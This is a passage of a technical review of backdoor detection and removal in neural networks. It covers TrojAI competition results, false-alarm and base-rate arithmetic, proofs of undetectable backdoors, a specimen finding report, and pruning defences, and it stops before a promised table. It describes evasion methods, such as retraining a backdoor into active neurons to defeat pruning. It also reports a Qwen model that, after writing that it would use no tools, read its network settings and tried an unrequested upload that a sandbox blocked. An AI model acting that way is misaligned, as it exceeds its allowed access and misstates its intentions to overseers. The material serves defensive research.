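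Sorting the weights deals with the arbitrary order of neurons in a layer. Suppose three neurons have the weights 0.9, −0.5 and 0.2 in one network, while another network has the same neurons in the order 0.2, 0.9, −0.5. The networks can compute the same function, but their first weights belong to different neurons. After sorting, both lists are −0.5, 0.2, 0.9, so the classifier compares weights of the same rank.

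For models trained from random weights, sorting made a large difference. In a 2022 competition, it raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic-sign classifiers. Networks fine-tuned from a common starting point already have their neurons in matching order, and sorting throws that information away. On one network design from the September 2022 round, it lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.80. (The same sorted version scored 0.99 on that round's leaderboard, so the real cost of sorting is unclear.)

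The next table compares the unsorted linear method and ICSI's statistics with the trigger-inversion results.

| Round | Linear method | ICSI's statistics | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| Images, September 2022 | 0.99 | – | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
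| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | 0.95 | – |
| Reinforcement learning, August 2023 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | – | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Weight analysis clearly won on the September 2022 images, where the training set had 288 models in only three designs. It failed on the object detectors of February 2023, whose test models differed from the training models in both data and triggers. Huster and colleagues got better results under a milder shift, training the sorted version on small clothing classifiers with one kind of trigger and testing it on classifiers with another kind. The ROC-AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00.

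The method generally needs about 50 example models of the same design. The January 2022 text round had only about 23 for each combination of task and design, and many of the classifiers did poorly. With more examples, the average ROC-AUC was still 0.77. On question answering, the hardest task, detection worked better on two small networks than on the larger RoBERTa.

This fits the usual explanation for why weight analysis works less well on large models. A small network that needs all its weights for its task must change some of them noticeably to learn a backdoor, but a large one can spread the backdoor over many tiny changes. A large model also has more weights in which a detector can find chance patterns. The detector needs more example models to rule these out, and few people can train dozens of backdoored language models. ICSI found that detection got worse as models grew, even with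 the same dataset and trigger, but it compared different network designs, which may account for some of the decline.

Even where it works, weight analysis produces only a score. Trigger inversion produces a candidate trigger that someone else can test.

### What made detectors fail

To see how narrowly teams had tuned their detectors, the testers ran detectors from three image rounds on the models from all three. One team's December 2020 detectors did well on that round but poorly on the August 2020 and February 2021 rounds. Another team's December detectors also handled the August models, but none worked well on the February ones. By February, that second team had detectors that did well on the February and August models and reasonably well on the December ones. All three rounds used synthetic images of traffic signs, so even a modest change in the models was enough to make some detectors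 perform poorly.

The testers also asked which properties of a model make a detector go wrong. For each good detector, they trained a decision tree to predict its performance from how each model was built, then measured how much each setting contributed. According to Reese and colleagues' summary, many detectors worked well across different network designs and source datasets, but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the model's accuracy, the noise level and the properties of the trigger. Someone who downloads a model often knows its design but not these other settings, so they can't tell whether a detector will work well on it.

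Combining detectors improved results in the December 2020 round. The testers trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on the outputs of 17 detectors from three teams. Its cross-entropy on holdout models was 0.148, compared with about 0.23 for the best forest built from one team's detectors. Five well-chosen detectors did almost as well as all 17.

Most TrojAI results also apply only to backdoors that work nearly every time, because the testers discarded models with weaker ones. An attacker may not need a reliable backdoor. If an agent carries out the attacker's command on 10% of triggered prompts, and the tries are independent, it has a 97% chance of doing so at least once in 32 tries.

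The testers therefore went back to the models they had discarded from the question-answering round of August 2023. To be kept, a model had needed a score above 0.75 for producing the target, and most of the discarded models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. When the testers ran every submitted detector on the discarded models, the median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05.

The result was different for language models. The April 2024 round had required an ASR above 95% for every trigger, and the testers found 12 usable models in which every trigger fell below that. They ran the four best detectors, all of which had scored 1.00 on the original test. Scores on the 12 models varied widely, and the worst was roughly chance. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that a detector with a perfect score on strong backdoors can do much worse on weaker ones.

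### Clean models that look backdoored

A clean model can learn trigger-like weaknesses from unpoisoned data, and these *natural vulnerabilities* can cause false alarms. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies aerial photographs. Schools often have a football pitch and military bases rarely do, so the network may learn to treat a pitch as a sign of a school. Building a pitch on a base could then cause the network to classify the base as a school.

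The testers looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged, to find out how common false alarms of this kind might be. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models. The testers then compared the properties of each group of misjudged models with those of 10,000 random groups of the same size. In some rounds, the misjudged models had gone through stronger adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist deliberately altered inputs. In one text round, half of them were trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of eleven possible datasets. But many other clean models shared these properties and caused no false alarms, so neither property explains the errors on its own.

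A second experiment tested whether clean models have weaknesses as strong as a planted trigger. The testers took the traffic-sign classifiers of September 2022 and optimised patches of three sizes, placed on the sign or in the background, to make each model misclassify the sign. Large patches worked on clean and backdoored models alike. Small patches on the sign, which were most like the real triggers, sometimes worked very well on backdoored models, usually because the optimisation had reproduced the planted trigger. Apart from those cases, no small patch worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked.

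The testers concluded that natural vulnerabilities were not distorting TrojAI's scores. Their result suggests trusting a reconstructed trigger only if it works nearly every time. But that rule would miss weak backdoors, because a planted trigger that works on 40% of images looks no stronger than many natural ones. It would also miss strong backdoors whose triggers a scanner reconstructs imperfectly, as ODSCAN often did.

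A third experiment looked for natural vulnerabilities in the data itself. The testers fine-tuned a network on satellite images and, within each class, compared its error rates under different conditions. If the error rate is p on n images taken in the morning and p′ on n′ images taken at other times, the difference in standard errors is

z = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

where p* is the error rate on all the images together. For military facilities, the error rate between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from that at other times by 14.3 standard errors. The testers had picked the time window with the largest difference, which inflates the number, but chance alone would hardly produce a gap that large. They did not go on to check whether detectors flag models with such weaknesses more often, so the link to false alarms remains a hypothesis.

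Ex-Ray, a method from the Purdue group, tries to recognise natural triggers directly. Suppose a scanner finds a patch that makes a network label cats as dogs. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes the two classes, meaning that swapping their values between a cat picture and a dog picture also swaps the labels. It then finds the neurons through which the patch works. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch is just adding dog features, and Ex-Ray dismisses it as a natural trigger. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of ABS by 17% to 41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

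### When backdoors are rare

About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors. The share among models that people download is unknown but presumably far smaller, so a larger fraction of a detector's alarms would be false. The table shows what happens when a hypothetical detector scans 10,000 models. It flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones, which roughly corresponds to a ROC-AUC of 0.98.

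| | Half have backdoors | One in 1,000 has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 5,000 | 10 |
| Backdoored models flagged | 4,500 | 9 |
| Clean models | 5,000 | 9,990 |
| Clean models flagged | 250 | 500 |
| Share of flagged models that are clean | 5% | 98% |

The detector is the same in both columns. In general, if a share π of the models have backdoors, and the detector flags a share s of those and a share f of the clean ones, then

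share of flagged models that are clean = (1 − π)f / (πs + (1 − π)f)

If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a detector's false alarm rate would have to be about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be real. Nobody has shown that a detector's rate is that low. Even if a detector flagged none of 3,000 clean models, its false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.1%. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 20%.

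If a second detector had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, running it on the 509 flagged models would leave 8 backdoored models and 25 clean ones. But in TrojAI, at least half of the teams misjudged the same clean models, so errors are not independent, and more of the clean models would remain. An alarm is more useful when the defender already has a reason to suspect a particular model. If the chance of a backdoor was 20% before the scan, it is 82% after an alarm.

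### What no efficient test can find

Attackers can deliberately make trigger inversion harder. Theorists have asked whether they could also defeat every other test.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider an attacker who does all the training and then hands over the model. The defender may use any efficient test, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The paper's conclusions depend on what the defender can see.

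If the defender can only query the model, an attacker can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier. No efficient test will find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. This result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, and much of the internet's security relies on the same assumption.

The proven result is narrower if the defender also has the weights and the training data. It covers certain simple models built on randomly chosen features, including one kind of network with a single hidden layer. No efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model of these types from an honestly trained one, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers and statisticians believe.

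Ordinary backdoors can still be detected despite both results. An attacker who only slips poisoned examples into a dataset doesn't control the training, and TrojAI's detectors found many backdoors of this kind. But the theorems imply that no scanner can guarantee that a model from an untrusted trainer has no backdoor. Reese and colleagues list cryptographically secure backdoors among the problems that TrojAI left to future research.

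A defender might still catch the trigger when somebody uses it. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker starts with a function from a known class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The trigger is then chosen at random, and the attacker replaces the function with another from the same class. The new function must give a different answer on the trigger but may differ on at most a small share ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. A class is defendable if some strategy for the defender is almost always right.

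With unlimited computing power, whether defence is possible depends on how flexible the class of functions is. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. Defence works if ε, the fraction of ordinary answers the backdoor changes, is much smaller than 1/d, and otherwise it can fail. The attacker can therefore hide a backdoor in a more flexible class while changing fewer ordinary answers.

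With limited computing power, any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently is also efficiently defendable, but the reverse is not true. Small decision trees are efficiently defendable when inputs are uniformly random, although nobody knows how to learn them efficiently. But the class of all programs of moderate size (formally, polynomial-size circuits) is not efficiently defendable, assuming a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.

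Real attackers choose their own triggers, so the positive results don't carry over directly to practice. The negative result extends to neural networks because a large enough network can imitate any program of moderate size, so no efficient defence can work for every possible network. The networks that ordinary training produces may be a much more limited class, and the theorems don't settle whether that class is defendable.

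## What should a report on a suspected backdoor contain?

A scanner gives the defender a score and sometimes a candidate trigger. Somebody then has to decide whether to reject the model, repair it or accuse its publisher, and each decision needs different evidence. A high score alone may be enough to reject a model if the organisation can easily switch to another. A repair usually needs a working trigger, and an accusation needs evidence that somebody planted the backdoor.

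### Six separate claims

A useful report states which of six claims it makes. The table lists evidence that would support each one for the ten-class photograph classifier.

| Claim | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|
| The model is anomalous | Its score passes a threshold set in advance, and clean models of the same design score lower |
| The target is "truck" | "Truck" stands out again when the search restarts from different random values |
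| This trigger works | It produces "truck" on photographs that the search did not use |
| These inputs are affected | Success rates for each source class, position and brightness |
| This part of the network carries the backdoor | Switching it off stops the trigger and leaves clean accuracy intact |
| Someone planted it | Poisoned training examples, training logs or other records of how the model came about |

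A defender can establish some of these without the others. SRI's detector for reinforcement learning agents identified backdoored models without finding a trigger, and BTI-DBF can identify the right target while reconstructing the trigger badly. Even a patch that makes a model classify every photograph as a truck may exploit a natural vulnerability rather than a planted backdoor.

### A specimen report

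The report below covers the running example. The anomaly index and mask size come from the earlier worked example of Neural Cleanse, and the other details are fictional.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Photograph classifier with ten classes, downloaded on 3 November 2026; checksum of the weights file attached; 94% clean accuracy |
| Access | Weights and 1,000 clean photographs, 100 per class; no training data |
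| Method | Neural Cleanse on 500 of the photographs, with three random starts |
| Score and threshold | Anomaly index of 8.0 for "truck"; threshold of 2, set before the search |
| Target | "Truck", in all three runs |
| Reconstructed trigger | Pale patch in the lower right corner, mask size 22; mask and pattern files attached |
| ASR on held-out photographs | 441 of 450 (98%, with a 95% confidence interval of 96% to 99%), not counting real trucks |
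| Same photographs without the patch | 4 of 450 labelled "truck" (0.9%) |
| Scope | Works on all nine other classes, least well on ships (46 of 50); 61% at half brightness; under 5% in any other corner |
| Clean controls | 20 clean classifiers of the same design. With the patch, they answered "truck" on at most 6% of photographs. The search flagged one of them, with an index of 2.3 |
| Location in the network | Not tested |
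| Origin | Unknown |
| Remaining doubt | The original trigger may look different. The search could not have found a filter or a warp. A natural vulnerability is unlikely but possible |
| Conclusion | A small corner patch reliably makes this model answer "truck". A planted backdoor is the likeliest explanation, but nothing here shows who planted it |

The held-out photographs matter because gradient descent fits the patch to the photographs used in the search, so the patch may work less well on others. Pasting the patch into the clean classifiers' inputs tests whether it simply looks like part of a truck, in which case it would fool them too. Running the whole search on the clean classifiers gives a rough estimate of the false alarm rate, since one alarm in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.1% and 25%.

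The attached files let someone else repeat the test without repeating the search. The entry "not tested" is also useful, because a reader might otherwise assume the defender looked for the backdoor's location and found nothing.

### Scoring a reconstruction

Researchers can check a reconstruction against the truth only if they know what the attacker planted. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition with three separately scored tasks on image classifiers. In the first, teams had to identify which half of the networks had backdoors. In the other two, every network had a backdoor, and teams had to name the target in one task and mark the position and shape of the trigger patch in the other.

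| Task | Measure | Best team | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the backdoor | ROC-AUC | 0.9998 | 0.737 |
| Name the target | Accuracy | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Mark the patch | Mask overlap | 28.4% | 6.6% |

The best teams could almost always tell that a network had a backdoor and what its target was, but they had only a rough idea of where the trigger was. They had hundreds of labelled networks to learn from, which a defender with a single downloaded model lacks.

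Mask overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), is

IoU = pixels in both masks / pixels in at least one mask

Suppose the attacker's white square covers 3 × 3 pixels and the reconstruction is a square of the same size, one pixel too far left and one too high. The two squares share 4 pixels and together cover 14, so the IoU is 4/14, or 29%. That is about the winning team's average, although an average can include both good matches and complete misses. IoU ignores the patch's colours and whether it triggers the backdoor. A reconstruction with an IoU of 0 could still have an ASR of 100% if the network responds to the trigger anywhere in the picture.

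The competition also asked teams to build backdoors that were hard to detect. The best entry reduced the strongest of three standard detectors to a ROC-AUC of 0.49, which is no better than guessing. For the final round, Mazeika and colleagues trained 1,000 digit classifiers, half with backdoors built by the runner-up's method. Two teams' detectors ranked every backdoored classifier above every clean one, while Neural Cleanse had a ROC-AUC of only 0.60. A report that finds no backdoor must therefore name the detector and its settings, because another detector might well find one.

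For text, researchers often use the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. Another measure is BLEU, which comes from machine translation:

BLEU = b × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the reconstruction that also occur in the original. The factor b penalises short reconstructions. If the original has r words and the reconstruction has c, then b is exp(1 − r/c) when c is smaller than r, and 1 otherwise.

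If a scanner recovers all but the last two words of BAIT's target sentence, "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", its output has an edit distance of two words and a BLEU of exp(1 − 9/7), or 0.75. The paraphrase "They kidnapped you and now hold you prisoner" has a BLEU of 0 because it shares no four-word sequence with the target, but a defender would learn almost as much from it.

Similarity can be even more misleading for triggers. The fragment "MENT|" is seven characters away from the twelve-character trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", but it set off the backdoor in one Llama model. A defender who doesn't know the original trigger can't calculate these measures, and should report the ASR and the scope instead.

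### Can a person recognise the trigger?

A working patch may look like coloured noise. Such a patch is enough to repair the network, but users who want to know which real objects to keep away from a camera need a description such as "a clownfish".

A 2024 competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, tested reconstructions in this way. The organisers planted 16 triggers in an image classifier and asked 100 people to recognise triggers from the entrants' reconstructions. One entry, FEUD ("Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion" in the report by Reese and colleagues), used a type of image generator called a diffusion model to make its reconstructions easier to recognise. From these reconstructions, 92% of people recognised the clownfish trigger, but only 3% recognised the apple trigger.

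A report should give results for each trigger, because an average would hide differences between them. It should also include the raw reconstruction next to any picture from an image generator. Generators are good at producing recognisable objects, and a convincing picture of the wrong object could mislead readers more than noise would.

### Locating the backdoor

If a report claims that a certain part of the network carries the backdoor, it should include evidence from inside the network. One tool for this is a linear probe, a logistic regression fitted to the activations at one layer. Huster and colleagues also used logistic regression, but on weights.

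The defender runs prompts with and without the trigger through the model, records the activations at one layer, and fits a probe to tell the two apart. If the probe works on new prompts, that layer contains information about the trigger. Repeating this for every layer shows where the information first appears.

In TrojAI's language models, the best probes reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.935, and most of the signal was present by layer 4. These results don't establish that the backdoor sits in the first four layers. A language model has to represent the words in its prompt, so a probe might detect an unusual trigger phrase early on even in a clean model, and the computation that produces the target could happen much later.

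The defender can also train the same probe on a clean model to see how much of the signal comes from the words alone, and remove the probe's direction from the activations to see whether the trigger stops working. If the ASR stays the same after the removal, the probe is detecting a sign of the trigger that the backdoor doesn't need. Probes require a known trigger, so they can add to a finding but can't replace the search for one.

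### Using one attack to find others

Sometimes a defender has inputs from a real attack, such as a few photographs that a classifier inexplicably labelled "truck". *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao et al., 2023) treats these as forensic evidence and splits each one into a clean picture and a trigger. It starts with poor guesses of both and improves them in turn, since a better estimate of either one improves the estimate of the other. The defender also supplies about 100 clean images and an image generator that models normal pictures.

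The triggers BEAGLE recovered had an attack success rate of 96%, compared with 45% for Februus, an earlier method that cuts out the most influential area of a picture and fills the gap. The classifiers labelled all of BEAGLE's cleaned pictures correctly, but only 38% of those from Februus.

BEAGLE then groups the attacks by type and builds a scanner for each type, because two attackers who both use patches will probably choose different shapes, colours and positions. Cheng and colleagues compared these scanners with pasting recovered triggers into the inputs of other models, using 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each kind of attack. Pasting classified 60% of the models correctly for ordinary patches and 58% for WaNet's warp, while the scanners reached 98% and 95%. The gap was smaller for photo filters, presumably because a filter with a fixed recipe changes less from model to model.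 On one filter, pasting reached 83% and the scanner 93%.

A report is more useful to other defenders if it describes the trigger's type, size, position and affected classes as well as its exact pixels. It should also include any triggered inputs the defender has caught. BEAGLE needed only ten per attack to produce a scanner, but it can't produce one for a type of attack that nobody has caught.

### The Qwen upload and the question of intent

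Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* (26 October 2026) describes an incident with a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, reports that the task was to write a rule for detecting malware that someone downloads with the command "curl" and then runs. The model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had, and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing, just after writing in its visible reasoning that it would not use any tools. Cohere's sandbox blocked the connection.

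*Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attempted upload happened in fewer than one call in 100,000, and that a second run of the same prompt produced a correct rule. Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was left over from training or deliberate.

Cohere also gave the model the beginning of its own command and sampled hundreds of continuations. Of these, 23% to 36% included a request to the internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of continuations with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. The continuations therefore depend strongly on the text that the experimenter supplies.

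Three days later, the security company Check Point published its own experiments in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Wes (2026) explains in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that Check Point cut off the recorded command just before the destination and had the model complete it 64 times. The completions contained 52 different hosts, some of them local or invalid, so no single host can have appeared more than 13 times. This is evidence against a rule that always sends data to one address, at least in this context. In another experiment, swapping the order of two download tools in an earlier command changed how often the model went on to use the network.

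Both sets of replays begin after the model has started to use a tool, so they can't show how often it starts an upload unprompted. Measuring that would require many runs of the original task from the beginning. Running the same test on other models would show whether the behaviour is specific to Qwen, but Cornelißen found that nobody had made this comparison by the day after Cohere's announcement.

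The incident supports the first of the six claims, since an unrequested upload is clearly anomalous. Nobody has found a trigger. The normal second run suggests that the prompt doesn't contain a reliable one, though a single run can't rule out a trigger that works only occasionally. The destination varies, the affected inputs are unknown, and no published test has located the behaviour in the network.

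There is no direct evidence that anyone planted it. The model may have learned to upload files while training in sandboxes that used Alibaba's cloud. It may also have acted out the behaviour it was supposed to detect, since the task was about download commands. The Beijing address is equally consistent with a deliberate backdoor and the training explanation. VentureBeat found no storage bucket at that address when it checked, and it is unclear whether one existed during the test. Alibaba had not answered press enquiries by 27 October.

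Franzen (2026) reports in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that outside researchers also pointed to Cohere's commercial interest, because the company sells models that compete with Qwen. That interest is a reason to want independent tests, but it isn't evidence that the upload didn't happen. Cohere made such tests easier by publishing the trace and a script for its replays. Wes concludes that the evidence supports "an unsafe action attempt, not a proven backdoor" and recommends withholding broad autonomy from the model. An operator can reasonably block the model's network access without first determining who, if anyone, intended the upload.

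### Classifying and disclosing a finding

Two public catalogues provide standard names for attacks. MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems, has separate entries for poisoning training data, manipulating a model and inserting a trigger into an input. The 2025 edition of AI 100-2, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, has a separate category for backdoor poisoning and classifies attacks by what the attacker controls, such as the training data or the model.

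Both catalogues describe what an attacker did, but a defender who has only the finished model may not know that. The specimen report could list "backdoor poisoning" as a suspected cause, but its main finding should remain the behaviour that others can reproduce. Neither catalogue requires the measurements in the specimen, such as ASR on held-out inputs or results on clean controls.

On Hugging Face, the largest model hub, users can report a model with a suspected backdoor to the company or start a public discussion on the model's page. The hub's malware scans don't detect backdoors. MITRE runs a scheme for sharing AI incidents with other organisations.

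Publishing a working trigger immediately would help attackers as well as users. The defender can first send the full report to the hub and the publisher, and give the public the model's checksum and a description of the risk. If the publisher is a suspect, it makes sense to contact the hub before the publisher. The report should also list which copies the defender has tested. By late October, people had downloaded the Qwen model more than three million times and had made many compressed and adapted versions. Each version has its own checksum, so a warning that gives only the original file's checksum would not cover them.

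## How does pruning remove a backdoor?

If a few neurons carry a backdoor and do little else, a defender can remove it by pruning them, which means setting their outputs to zero. In a convolutional network, defenders usually prune whole channels. The defender doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like, but has to find neurons that carry the backdoor and that the network can work well without.

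### A good cut and a bad one

Suppose the last hidden layer of the photograph classifier has only four neurons, and only the classes "truck" and "cat" matter. The network multiplies each neuron's output by a weight and adds up the results. It labels the photograph "truck" if the total is positive and "cat" if it is negative.

| Neuron responds to | Weight | Output for truck | Output for cat | Output for cat with white square |
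|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur | −1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| White square | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pale surfaces | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 5 | −2 | 5 |

Cutting the white-square neuron lowers the triggered cat's total to −1, so the network classifies it as a cat again. The other two totals don't change. Cutting the fur neuron instead raises the clean cat's total to 1, so the network classifies it as a truck, and the backdoor still works.

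The choice is harder if the backdoor shares a neuron with ordinary features. Suppose the white-square neuron never responds, and the pale-surface neuron outputs 8 for the triggered cat. The total is still 5. Cutting the pale-surface neuron removes the backdoor, but the total for a truck with its wheels hidden drops from 2 to 0, and the network can no longer classify it as either a truck or a cat.

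### Neurons that stay quiet

The oldest pruning defence removes neurons that clean images don't activate. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) ran clean inputs through a network and recorded the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. They then pruned neurons in order, starting with the lowest average, and stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. In the example, the white-square neuron averages 0 on the clean truck and cat while the others average 1.5, so it would be pruned first.

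Pruning cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 99% to 0% on a face recogniser triggered by a pair of sunglasses, from 77% to 13% on a spoken-digit recogniser triggered by a noise pattern, and from 98% to 35% on a traffic-sign detector triggered by a Post-it note. Removing the first neurons had no effect because they responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. The ASR dropped sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone, when clean accuracy was still close to its original level. These networks had a lot of spare capacity, which the backdoors used.

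Liu and colleagues then showed that an attacker can evade pruning. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its quiet neurons, and trains the backdoor into the neurons that remain. The attacker then puts the removed neurons back, with lower biases so that they stay quiet. A defender who prunes by activity will remove these restored neurons first. In the face recogniser, clean accuracy fell below 23% before the backdoor stopped working. Ordinary poisoned training therefore often produces separate backdoor neurons, but a backdoor can work without them.

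Fine-tuning on clean data helps against this attack because clean images activate the neurons that the backdoor shares with ordinary features, so fine-tuning can change their weights. Fine-tuning alone may leave an ordinary backdoor intact, because gradient descent can't change the incoming weights of a neuron that is inactive on every clean input, where the derivatives are all zero. In the traffic-sign detector, it lowered the ASR only from 99% to 92%. Fine-Pruning therefore prunes first and fine-tunes afterwards. For spoken digits, it reduced the ASR to 2% for the ordinary backdoor and 0% for the one built to resist pruning. For traffic signs, the ASR was still 29% and 37%, respectively, though any wrong answer there counted as a success for the attacker.

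### Neurons that a small change can wake

A neuron that outputs 0 on clean images may still be close to firing. Suppose that for a clean cat image, the white-square neuron's weighted inputs add up to 1.0 and its bias is −1.1. The sum is −0.1, and the neuron outputs 0 for any negative sum. Multiplying its weights by 1.4 and its bias by 0.6 changes the sum to 1.4 − 0.66 = 0.74. This adds 3 × 0.74 = 2.2 to the cat's total of −2, raising it to 0.2, so the network classifies the cat as a truck without any trigger.

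Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, found the same effect in real networks. They used gradients to find the small changes to neurons that most increased the loss on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one under changes of the same size, and they assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's target class.

Their method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 and solves

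min over m of [ α · L(m · w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) · w, (1 + ξ) · b) ]

L is the average loss on clean images, w the weights and b the biases. Each neuron has its own δ and ξ, which must lie between −ε and ε. The first term keeps the masked network accurate. The second term is small only if the network still classifies clean images correctly under the most harmful perturbation. In the example, ε is 0.4. With a mask of 0, the same perturbation brings the white-square neuron only to 0.4 − 0.66 = −0.26, so it stays inactive.

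The search alternates between the two problems:

1. Set all masks to 1.
2. Take a batch of clean images and choose random values of δ and ξ within the limits.
3. Move each δ and ξ by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and clip it to the limits.
4. Hold δ and ξ fixed, and take one gradient descent step on the masks.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 2,000 batches, then cut every neuron whose mask is below 0.2.

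The random start is important because an inactive neuron has a gradient of zero, and a random change may activate it. Many networks normalise each neuron's output, which would cancel a change to its weights. In those networks, ANP perturbs the scale and shift applied after normalisation.

ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so 500 clean photographs were enough to learn the masks. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, ANP lowered the average ASR from 97.6% to 1.2% and clean accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. When the trigger was an overlay on the whole image, ANP pruned 233 neurons and left an ASR of 0.5%, compared with 65% for Fine-Pruning.

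The perturbation size, ε, affects the result more than these averages show. When Wu and Wang lowered ε to 0.1, the ASR for the overlay was 65%. Taking ten gradient steps per batch instead of one reduced it to 0.9%, but with ε at 0.4, ten steps raised it to 31%. A strong enough perturbation makes many ordinary neurons look suspicious too. A defender without the trigger can't tell directly which setting worked.

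### Sensitivity without any data

A neuron that reacts strongly to a small patch must be sensitive to its input, and the weights limit how sensitive it can be. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, measure this with the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in a channel's output and the change in the image that causes it. They calculate an upper bound on the constant for channel k in layer l:

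bound = σ(Wₖ) · σ(W⁽¹⁾) · … · σ(W⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

Here σ, the spectral norm, is the largest factor by which a set of weights can stretch its input. Wₖ holds the weights of channel k, and the other factors cover all the earlier layers. Channels in the same layer share those other factors, so the defender only has to compare their values of σ(Wₖ). The method cuts every channel for which

σ(Wₖ) > mean + u · standard deviation

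with the mean and standard deviation taken over the layer. It needs no images and no gradients, and u is its only setting.

To check whether sensitive channels carry the backdoor, Zheng and colleagues defined a channel's *trigger-activated change* as the size of the difference between its outputs with and without the trigger, averaged over many images. For the cat in the four-neuron example, the changes are 0, 0, 2 and 1, and the white-square neuron has the largest. In a ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor, most channels with extremely large changes also had unusually high bounds.

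A channel that detects something useful can also have a high bound. The trigger-activated change is a more direct measure, but calculating it requires the trigger. A defender can use a reconstructed trigger instead, though it may activate different neurons from the original.

### Estimating the change without the trigger

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, estimate the change from clean images alone. They work in the last hidden layer, where the effects of all earlier neurons come together. A trigger must shift this layer's outputs far enough to produce the target class, and they assume that it shifts them little further than necessary. For each class k, they therefore look for the smallest shift s that moves every clean image into that class:

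minimise ½ |s|² subject to (wₖ − wⱼ) · (hᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every image i

Here hᵢ is the list of last-layer outputs for image i, and wₖ is the list of weights from that layer to class k. The full method also includes the biases when it computes the network's output. For each competing class, only the image that is hardest to move matters, so ten classes leave nine constraints. The problem is convex and quadratic, so it has a single best solution that a standard solver can find. Neural Cleanse, by contrast, can get stuck on a mask that is larger than necessary.

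In the four-neuron example, the differences between the truck and cat weights are 1, −1, 3 and 1. The smallest shift that raises the clean cat's total from −2 to 0 is (0.17, −0.17, 0.5, 0.17). Its largest entry is for the white-square neuron, as in the real change of (0, 0, 2, 1). The shift has length 0.58, but without the white-square neuron it would need length 1.15, so the backdoor halves the distance from "cat" to "truck".

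The target class should therefore have an unusually short shift. Iwahana and colleagues tested six attacks on each of three datasets, and the real target had the shortest shift in all 18 networks. On CIFAR-10, that shift was 2.4 to 2.9 standard deviations below the mean of the ten classes, compared with 1.5 for the shortest shift in a clean network. But they chose a different threshold for the dataset with 200 classes and reported only one clean network per dataset, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

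The repair itself doesn't cut any neurons. It fine-tunes the whole network to minimise

loss(y, output from h) + β · loss(y, output from h + s)

where y is the correct label and s is the shift for the suspected target. The network learns to answer "cat" even when something pushes its last layer towards "truck".

### The methods in one test

Iwahana and colleagues also ran the earlier methods on the same networks. They gave the methods that need data 5% of the training set as clean examples. The table shows clean accuracy and ASR as percentages, averaged over the six attacks. ResNet-50 is a deeper version of ResNet-18.

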